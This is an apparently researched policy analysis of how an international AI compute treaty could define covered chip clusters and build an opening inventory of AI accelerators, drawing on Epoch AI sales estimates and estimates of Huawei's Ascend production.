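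On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 undeclared H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft requires monitoring, in 7.3 days. They would need about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement, and two years to reach 10^24. A threshold of 16 H100s therefore hinders training a large new model much more than modifying an existing one. It also allows people to run existing models. Barnett puts the largest open models at around one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a legal set of chips could hold and run one of them.

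Any threshold would need regular revision. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster size immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the training limit. New models would be tested on a broad set of tasks, and the limit would be lowered whenever one matches earlier performance with less computing power. This bases the limit on evidence, but the panel can respond only to models that someone has already trained and shown to it.

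### MIRI's covered cluster

MIRI's definition is the most detailed of these, and it doesn't depend on what the owner uses the chips for. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if any of three things is true:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
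- their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Their examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer and three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

The original definition limited only computing capacity. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an additional limit of 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The concern was that someone might spread one training run over many sites, each too small to declare. The draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI expects the memory limit to make such a scheme more expensive and easier to detect.

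Al Ramiah and colleagues argued against using memory and network measurements as a trigger, because these are complex and vary between systems, but would keep them for secondary checks. They object mainly to measures of memory speed, which depend on the workload. MIRI's limit is a number of gigabytes, which an inspector can read off a specification sheet, so the objection applies less to it.

The amendment did not update the draft's article requiring owners to move covered clusters into declared facilities. That article still describes covered clusters as sets with a capacity of more than 16 H100e and permits smaller sets to stay outside. An owner whose chips exceed only the memory limit could therefore claim that the article allows them to stay outside. Negotiators would have to correct the article before anyone relied on it.

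### Hard cases

The two limits apply very differently across chips. This table gives the smallest number of each chip that exceeds each limit, based on Nvidia's specifications for the larger-memory versions of the V100 and A100.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory (GB) | Chips that exceed the capacity limit | Chips that exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 32 | 127 | 41 |
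| A100 | 312 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 17 | 10 |

The amendment works as MIRI intended for the H200, which the think tank IFP describes as essentially an H100 with more memory. The effect on older chips is larger, and MIRI's announcement doesn't discuss it.

**A university's A100 servers.** A standard server holds eight A100s. Under the original definition, a university could keep six servers in one room without declaring them. Now it can keep two, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory between them, and a third would make the set a covered cluster. Large academic centers exceed the limit under either definition. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 752 A100s for the Berzelius system in Linköping, Sweden. It also lists 16 for Gadi, an Australian supercomputer. Counted alone, those 16 exceed neither limit, but MIRI's examples include every supercomputer.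 If three departments each own one server, in different buildings on a fast campus network, they may jointly own a covered cluster without knowing it, so an inspectorate would do better to make the university responsible for declaring the servers.

Researchers are phasing out the V100. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions of the V100 in research papers fell 34 percent in a year, while mentions of the A100 held steady. Under the memory limit, 41 retired V100s in a storeroom count as a covered cluster, although together they have only about five H100e of computing capacity.

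The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed but uses the 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. A V100 therefore counts as 0.06 H100e in Epoch AI's unit and 0.13 in MIRI's. If a treaty used Epoch AI's unit with a capacity line of 16 and no memory limit, an owner could keep 253 V100s undeclared instead of 126. Epoch AI's method is reasonable for estimating the world's total, where V100s hardly matter, but a legal limit applies to individual owners, and one of them could have a room full of V100s.

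**A rack of gaming cards.** The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, so a gaming card may count. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so it would take roughly 50 to 160 cards to exceed the capacity limit. A rack of twenty is well below that. For the memory limit, MIRI's announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards generally lack, but its definition refers to accelerator memory of any kind. Under the definition, 54 cards with 24 GB each would exceed the limit.

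**Chips that gain from newer number formats.** Owners can gain useful computing power without buying more chips. When developers learned to train large models in 8-bit arithmetic, every H100 already sold could do up to twice as much training work, though the V100 gained nothing. Scher and colleagues partly address this by counting 8-bit operations in full toward the training limits, so a violator can't halve a run's official size by using smaller numbers.

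They also allow two ways to calculate an H100e: the 16-bit speed, or a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input. Both methods give the same result for the H100. But a future chip that matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and ran eight times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit would count as one H100e by the first method and two by the second. The higher figure is the cautious choice, at least once anyone can train useful models in 4-bit arithmetic.

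Some gains appear in neither figure. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that splits the work of running a model between two groups of chips, one for the part that needs the most memory and one for the part that needs the most arithmetic. The chips get more done at the same rated speed. This example is about running models, not training them, but it is still a reason to record how chips are connected as well as how many there are.

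**Spare parts and bare dies.** The definition of a covered cluster applies to any set of AI chips, so 17 H100s in a crate count even if nobody has plugged them in. The draft also treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until its technical body certifies their destruction. This rules out the easiest excuse for a missing chip, which is that it broke or was scrapped. The draft bans the resale of salvaged parts without permission.

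A bare die, a piece of silicon not yet packaged with memory, is harder to classify. It can't compute anything until a packaging plant turns it into a complete accelerator, so an owner could argue that its capacity is zero. The safest rule would be to count every die as the finished chip it could become, and to record loose high-bandwidth memory separately, because it performs no FLOP and so would not appear in any total of H100e.

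## Building the opening inventory from sales records

Once an inspectorate has decided which chips count, it needs to learn roughly how many exist from someone other than the owners who will declare them. The obvious source is the sellers, since a few companies design most of the world's AI accelerators. These companies report their revenue to investors but seldom publish how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes an attempt to work out the number from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and news stories. An inspectorate without special access would have to begin in much the same way.

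### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its accounts are also the most informative. Every quarter it reports its revenue from "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them. For each model of chip, Epoch AI in effect calculates:

*chips sold = compute revenue × share that is hardware × share earned by that model ÷ average price*

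Nvidia regularly publishes only the first of these inputs. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue. It estimates each chip model's share from remarks on earnings calls and takes prices from news reports and analysts.

The table is a simplified version for Nvidia's financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, when compute revenue was $102.3 billion. It counts 97 percent of that as hardware revenue and assigns 13 percent of the hardware revenue to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia reported about $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation that year. The table assigns the remaining hardware revenue to the H100 and H200.

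| Chips | Revenue ($ billion) | Average price ($) | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 75.3 | 28,200 | 2,670,000 | 1 | 2,670,000 |
| H20 | 12.9 | 12,200 | 1,060,000 | 0.15 | 160,000 |
| Blackwell | 11.0 | 37,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 | 740,000 |
| Total | 99.2 | | 4,030,000 | | 3,570,000 |

Epoch AI's own model works quarter by quarter and uses ranges instead of single values. For calendar year 2024 it gives about 2.7 million H100s and H200s and 960,000 H20s, which roughly agree with the simpler calculation.

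Price is the weakest input. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, and reported H100 prices ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Using that price in the first row of the table would raise the estimate from 2.67 million chips to 3.0 million for the same revenue.

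Huang's statement also allows a direct check of Epoch AI's model. He put Nvidia's sales outside China through October 2025 at four million H100s and H200s and three million Blackwells. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is good agreement for an estimate from public accounts. But at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, its total was about 850,000 H100e too low, even though Nvidia is the maker that outsiders know best. That shortfall is about a hundred times the 8,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

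The method also can't separate H100s from H200s, because Nvidia never published the split. This hardly matters for computing power, but it matters more under MIRI's memory limit, because the H200 has more memory.

### Chips that never reach the market

Google designs its TPUs and was their only direct buyer until 2026, so no company's accounts show TPU sales to outside customers. But Google's supplier, Broadcom, does report its AI hardware revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Broadcom turns Google's designs into manufacturable chips and orders them from TSMC. Custom accelerators made up about 65 percent of Broadcom's AI hardware revenue, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that Google paid around $12 billion of that.

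To convert dollars into chip counts, the researchers estimate what each TPU costs to manufacture and add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7, but one research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same money. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The difference between the ends of that range, 1.4 million H100e, is more than all the computing power Epoch AI attributes to Chinese buyers.

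AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators on the open market, reports combined sales for its AI chips and ordinary server processors. The researchers separate the two using the company's occasional remarks, such as its statement that AI chip sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. In January 2026 it put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It had no sales figures, so it estimated how many chips two large Amazon sites held and guessed what share of the total that was. Epoch AI wrote in its database that month that its researchers were "relatively confident" that the number exceeded two million. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Since about 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, the correction lowered the estimate of the world's stock by more than 700,000 H100e.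 An inspectorate using the January figure as its control total would have asked Amazon to account for 1.1 million chips that didn't exist.

Epoch AI's data leaves out some makers altogether. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of accelerators of its own design, most of them probably much weaker than an H100, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and others have also made some. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips likely make up less than 10 percent of global computing power. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of trends, but 10 percent of 20 million H100e would be a gap of two million in an inventory.

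### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's first published total, in January 2026, was more than 15 million H100e. Its later figure for sales through the end of 2025 is about 20 million, of which roughly half or somewhat more came in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled that year.

Growth has slowed since 2023 but is still fast. In 2023, the computing power sold each quarter was rising at a rate of about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the stock would pass 50 million H100e by the end of December.

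At that pace the world adds about 600,000 H100e a week, so an opening inventory needs a single cut-off date that everyone uses. If two companies closed their books a week apart, the discrepancy could be larger than most clusters, even if both reported honestly. Public accounts are much less precise about dates. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so Epoch AI fits its quarters to the calendar by assuming steady sales within each one.

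Chips in transit cause a similar problem. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. The server maker then needs time to build and deliver the machine, and installing it can take weeks or months more. Nvidia also ended 2025 with $21 billion of inventory that Epoch AI does not assign to any owner. The inspectorate would need a row in its accounts for each of these stages, or it would count some chips twice and miss others.

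### Dividing the total among owners

Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each customer buys, but it tells investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, which through 2024 gave Microsoft about 21 percent of data center revenue, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each. It then checks whether the implied purchases fit each company's reported capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 because otherwise the portion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom.

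Large buyers get discounts, so their share of the chips is slightly larger than their share of the money. If the large buyers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everybody else, then compared with the market average they get more chips per dollar by a factor of

*(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

With *h* at one half and a discount of 10 percent, the factor is 1.06.

Better disclosure makes a large difference, as it does for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave told the US securities regulator that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts of new capacity for each added GPU. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated how much power each newer model needs and calculated that CoreWeave had about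 497,000 GPUs installed. A fleet of that size should have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. An inspectorate could run the same test on any cloud company whose declaration looked low.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to divide up the stock at the end of 2025. They call their units chips, but the figures only make sense as H100e. They attribute 1.12 million to China, which almost exactly matches the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's legal exports (about 400,000 H100e) and Huawei's output (710,000). The number of physical chips in China must be far higher, since Nvidia sold some 960,000 H20s in 2024 alone.

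| Entry | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded sales | 20.2 | 100% |
| Sales traced to named companies | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| All other buyers | 3.36 | 16.6% |

Seven companies appear to hold all of the traced part, about 15.7 million H100e. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 14.3 million, CoreWeave about 0.85 million and the AI developer xAI about 0.55 million. A few dozen people in these companies' finance departments could probably replace most of the estimates above with actual figures.

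This table can't be used to detect missing chips the way a nuclear plant's balance is used to detect missing material, although both have one row for what came in and others for where it went. Epoch AI calculates the last row by subtracting everything else from the total, so the table balances however many chips are missing. The American uranium account balanced for the same reason, because it counted 3.2 tonnes that nobody could find as removals. Errors elsewhere in the table also end up in the last row, which covers other buyers. If the total were 10 percent too high, two million of the 3.36 million H100e in that row would not exist.

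Many of the other buyers are ordinary businesses. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of this hardware, and some run projects that governments in Canada, France or Singapore have promoted as national AI capacity. Tesla has said it had 120,000 H100e in September 2025. The row probably also contains most of the chips smuggled to China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 660,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave on the order of a million units without a known owner.

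### An owner is not an address

An inspector who knows only that Microsoft owns a chip doesn't know which building it is in, or even which country, because American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the large facilities that Epoch AI had identified held 15 percent of the stock, or about 3 million H100e. At least 12.7 million H100e therefore had a known owner but no known building.

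Outsiders have since found many more of the buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its survey covered 44 percent of global AI computing power at 86 sites. But the global stock was also growing, so the amount left to find may have increased. If the stock had reached about 40 million H100e by then, the 56 percent not covered would have been 22 million, compared with 17 million when the survey covered only 15 percent.

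The owner is often not the user either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds and then rents it out. The owner, the cloud company that signed the contract and the developer training a model could then all be different firms, and each might assume one of the others had filed the declaration. The simplest rule would be to make whoever controls the building responsible for filing it, with the owner's list as a check.

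### Legal sales to China

Foreign chips that China bought legally are easier to count than the rest of its stock because the seller has invoices. Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted exports in 2022. Nvidia then offered versions that met the rules. It sold the A800 and H800 until the United States banned them in October 2023, and the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of Nvidia's total legal sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

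Converting these sales to H100e understates how many chips inspectors would have to find. The 960,000 H20s sold in 2024 come to only 144,000 H100e, but the inspectorate would have to find all 960,000. Some chips made for the Chinese market may also be outside China. In the last quarter of H20 sales, Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China, or around 44,000 chips at 2025 prices.

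In January 2026 the US government began to license exports of the far stronger H200 case by case. According to IFP, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of them by then, enough to nearly triple the 1.12 million H100e that China had bought or made. But orders and licences are poor evidence of deliveries. Nvidia had received licences but, according to Epoch AI, had shipped nothing by the end of its financial quarter that month. The newsletter Chip Briefing (2026) later ran the headline "H200s finally make it to China". An inventory should count only deliveries, which an inspectorate would want to verify by comparing Nvidia's shipping records with China's customs entries.

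### Better records

An inspectorate with legal powers could demand the internal records that companies keep for their own reasons, rather than infer chip counts from earnings calls. It would need more than one kind of record, since each covers a different part of a chip's life.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' serial numbers | How many chips passed final testing, and which ones | Where they went after the first buyer |
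| Server makers' shipping lists | Which chips are in which server, and the delivery address | Any later move |
| Warranty and repair logs | Who was running a chip on a known date | Chips that never failed or were out of warranty |
| Customs entries | Which country a shipment entered | The building, and often the exact model |
| Memory and packaging output | An independent limit on how many chips exist | Who has them |
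| Owners' asset registers | Current holdings, site by site | Anything the owner leaves out |

The most useful step would be to match chipmakers' serial numbers with those on server makers' shipping lists. Nvidia may know only that it sold chips to Supermicro, but Supermicro should know which customer received the finished servers. Warranty logs could then help trace some of the chips that moved afterwards, since anyone requesting a replacement has to give a delivery address. A repair request from a company that never bought the server would be a good reason to ask questions.

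Customs data already show roughly where the chips went. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The data are better for tracing chips to countries than to companies, and they don't cover chips that never cross a border.

Memory and packaging records are valuable because they don't depend on prices or on the word of the company that sold the chips. Suppose Nvidia declares a production run of one million H100s, which at 80 GB each contain 80 million GB of high-bandwidth memory. If the packaging plants used 88 million GB for the run, the extra 8 million GB would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Some of it will have gone into packages that failed their tests, so the inspectorate would also need to see the scrap records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how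 much memory, packaging and advanced logic the leading designers use. These estimates build on the same sales data, so an independent check would need the records of SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC.

For chips that companies design for themselves, these supply records may be the only outside evidence. Google could declare its TPUs from its own asset register, and the inspectorate could compare the list with Broadcom's deliveries and TSMC's output. This check would work less well for Amazon, which owns the firm that designs its Trainium chips and relies less on outside partners than Google does. But Amazon still has to buy memory and manufacturing from other companies.

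All of this could feed a registry, a permanent list that links each chip to an owner and a place. Koopmanschap and Barten found the idea in seven of the eight proposals they compared, all but the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They class it with the measures for following new chips, and it would work best for these because a new chip can be registered at the factory. For an old chip, somebody has to reconstruct the entry from existing records, and it will be no better than those records.

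### Where the trail breaks

Resale is the most common way to lose track of a chip. The chip maker's records end with the first buyer or the server maker's customer, and a second owner has no contract with the chip maker or the server maker. If the warranty has expired, the new owner may never contact the chip maker. An inspectorate could require the first buyer to name the second, but after two or three sales it would depend on small dealers who may not have recorded serial numbers.

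Ownership can also be unclear even when the chips haven't moved. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, and Epoch AI notes that other companies use joint ventures or borrow against their hardware. If such a borrower went bankrupt, its chips might pass to a lender that has never run a data center, and then to the highest bidder at auction. The inspectorate should have courts and lenders report these transfers, because the bankrupt company may soon have no staff to do so.

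Scrapped chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning sensibly that recent sales outweigh old ones. For CoreWeave, though, it had to assume that the company retired about half of its 2022 stock of 17,000 GPUs in 2023. An inspectorate would need to know whether those roughly 8,500 GPUs went to a recycler or to another owner. MIRI's draft treaty requires certified destruction, but chips scrapped before a treaty have no certificates.

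The inspectorate must then either accept owners' unproven claims that they threw chips away or list all those chips as missing indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022. If owners had discarded a tenth of them without keeping proof, 70,000 chips (22,000 H100e) from that one model and year would be unaccounted for, and a violator could hide a useful cluster among them.

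Still older chips have no public total to check against. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures begin in 2022, but the A100 went on sale in June 2020 and the V100 even earlier. Nvidia and the server makers presumably have ledgers for those years, unless those records have been deleted. They could be as useful as the old operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant. Governments could, at very little cost, ask chip companies to keep them now, years before anyone agrees on a treaty.

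## Chips made outside foreign sales records

Complete sales records from Nvidia and the server makers would still leave out the chips China makes for itself. Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators in China, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC increasingly manufactures them there, and Chinese companies buy them. Without foreign invoices or customs entries, outsiders have to estimate how many chips the factories could have made.

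### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints its designs on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, some of which don't work. A packaging plant joins the good dies to memory, and some of the packages fail too. For one type of chip, a year's output is at most

*wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield*

where the two yields are the shares of dies and packages that work. Each chip also needs memory, so if there is only enough memory for a smaller number, that number is the limit.

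The example below is for Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each. By the usual geometric approximation, a wafer 300 millimeters across has room for about 143 of them. Yield is harder to pin down. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips, which presumably describe the older 910 series, with dies of about 665 square millimeters. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a smaller die is more likely to escape them:

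*yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)*

With the same density of defects, 5 to 20 percent for the old die becomes 16 to 38 percent for the new one.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascends share this capacity with phone processors, and Patel and colleagues thought 20,000 wafers a month would be plenty for Ascends. The table uses that figure as its high case. Its lower wafer figures are assumptions, and so is the range around the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI uses.

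| Ascend 950 in 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Die yield | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Chips the factories could finish | 480,000 | 2.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Chips there is enough memory for | 240,000 | 1.07 million | 2.14 million |
| Chips produced | 240,000 | 1.07 million | 2.14 million |

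The low estimate for memory is Epoch AI's median for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone. The middle estimate adds 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM and 750,000 with slower memory, and the high estimate is double the middle one.

Memory supply limits the number of chips in all three columns. Starting from the middle case, changing either yield to its low or high value does not change this number. Halving the wafers lowers it only slightly, to about 1.0 million. Raising the memory supply from its low to its high value increases it from 240,000 to 2.0 million, where factory capacity becomes the limit.

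Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a fresh wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Many of the chips finished in 2026 therefore began as wafers in 2025, when capacity was smaller. Epoch AI makes a similar correction for memory by treating capacity forecasts as year-end rates and allowing five months for production. Together, these two adjustments cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

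Specialists disagree about whether memory is the main constraint. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, thinks the main bottleneck is advanced wafer production, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues think it is HBM. The answer may depend partly on the chip. At the middle yield, a wafer provides about 41 good dies for the 950 but only 10 for the older 910C, which also needs two per chip. Making 430,000 of the 910C, the number Epoch AI expects for 2026, would take about 107,000 wafers, nearly the whole year's supply in the middle case, unless Huawei already has the dies.

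### How Huawei loosened the memory limit

Much of Huawei's HBM came from abroad. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

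The main Chinese alternative to foreign HBM suppliers is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips that year without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models.

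Huawei used slower memory in one version of its new chip, the 950PR, probably close to the kind found in phones. Slower memory is tolerable when a model processes its prompt, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating the answer. Huawei reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the other version, the 950DT. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's Ascend chips made in 2026 to contain no HBM, so an inspectorate that counted only HBM would miss about 750,000 chips.

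There are still signs of a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for all of 2026, though some of DeepSeek's chips may come from later production. Huawei now designs its own memory for the 950 series but has disclosed little about how much of that memory it makes.

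Smuggled HBM is the least certain source. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It treated their unusually high revenue as smuggling income and converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed by September 2025, though others might exist.

### Dies bought through intermediaries

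Huawei also obtained processor dies from TSMC, although US rules barred this. It used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of wafers, which contained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies at about $170 each. TSMC therefore has a record of the sale, but under Sophgo's name rather than Huawei's.

That purchase may explain most Ascends in existence at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's figures of about 600,000 910Bs, which take one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which take two. Together they contain 1.9 million dies, and making them would have taken 2.4 million if 20 percent were lost in packaging. TSMC's dies alone would have been enough. IFP reported in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR),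 raises the possibility that SMIC had made few or no Ascend dies.

Patel and colleagues think SMIC was already making Ascend dies in large numbers by then. If so, Huawei must have ended 2025 with a large stock of loose dies and no memory for them. An inspectorate would have to find these too, since a later delivery of memory could turn them into accelerators within months. The 950 can't use TSMC's old dies, so its arrival in volume in early 2026 is good evidence that SMIC can now produce Ascend dies, unless Huawei has found another foreign source.

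Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still used shell companies in 2025 to have networking chips and data-center processors made at TSMC. In testimony to a Senate committee titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) warned of a possible gap in US rules that could let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. TSMC could search its records for suspicious orders by comparing the designs it printed with Ascend dies from a teardown, because ordering under another company's name doesn't change the pattern on the chip.

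### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. That June, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Two months later, a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described this as the number Huawei could manufacture indigenously. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, but they counted all finished Ascends, including those with TSMC dies. The two numbers would be consistent if three-quarters of the year's chips used TSMC dies, but Patel and colleagues think SMIC made far more dies than the official figure implies.

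McGuire chose 400,000 as a middle case for 2025 and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one, double the highest public estimate McGuire had found. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is now 800,000.

IFP estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is an Nvidia chip worth about 3.8 H100e, so this is roughly 235,000 to 610,000 H100e. The low end assumes that Huawei runs short of HBM. The high end comes from a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes those plans as about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the product line. IFP elsewhere treats 2.9 million dies as 290,000 B300-equivalents, or ten dies to one. At that ratio, 1.6 million dies equal 160,000 B300-equivalents, so the high end appears to assume that every die ends up in a working chip.

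The newest estimate, Epoch AI's median for 2026, is above that range at 1.5 million Ascends (880,000 H100e). The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship that many.

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | H100e in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (Chinese-made) | – | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | – |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | – |
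| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000 | about 235,000 |
| IFP | – | – | 235,000–610,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The increase between late 2025 and late 2026 comes mainly from chips without HBM, which the low forecasts didn't account for. Feith was still citing IFP's range in June 2026, three months after the 950PR went on sale.

Most of the low figures also come from people arguing about export controls. McGuire, IFP and Feith all cite Huawei's small output as evidence that the controls work. Their conclusion that Huawei is far behind holds even with Epoch AI's figure, which is less than 4 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. But an inspectorate needs the absolute number, and the lowest and highest estimates for 2026 differ by about 645,000 H100e, enough for about 80 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting a year.

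### Other Chinese designers

ChinaTalk estimates that nine Chinese designers other than Huawei had sold about 1.2 million accelerators, nearly as many as Huawei. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, accounts for 470,000 of them, Baidu's Kunlunxin for 200,000 and Cambricon for 170,000. Most of these chips are weak, and together they provide only about 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The total for all Chinese designers is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The other nine designers matter less to an inventory of computing power than to inspectors, who would have nearly twice as many chips to find as Huawei has sold.

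Several of these designers plan to sell shares to the public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to include more information about shipments.

Adding up the companies' targets would overstate the total, because the companies compete for the same supplies. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Chan, but Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC would have to supply the wafers alongside its commitments to Huawei and others. Counting wafers at the factory avoids this problem because each wafer goes to only one customer.

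### What inspectors would ask for

With access to SMIC, an inspectorate could replace most of these guesses with records. Each record has a weakness, so they are most useful when compared.

| Record | What inspectors could learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Wafers started and finished, by product | The factory writes them itself |
| Die test results | How many dies worked | A cheat could report good dies as failures |
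| Mask purchases | Which designs the factory prints | One set of masks can print many wafers |
| Chemical purchases | Roughly how much work the factory did | Phone chips need the same chemicals |
| Tool service records | Where each machine is and how hard it has worked | The owner may do its own repairs |
| Memory deliveries | A limit on finished accelerators | Some accelerators use ordinary memory |

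Misreporting yield is the easiest way to cheat. In the middle case above, one percentage point of die yield equals about 69,000 finished chips a year, or roughly 34,000 H100e. A factory that reported a yield of 25 percent when the true figure was 29 could set aside enough dies for 275,000 chips while still reporting its wafer count accurately. The inspectorate should therefore require factories to keep their failed dies, and it should test a random sample and watch the rest being crushed.

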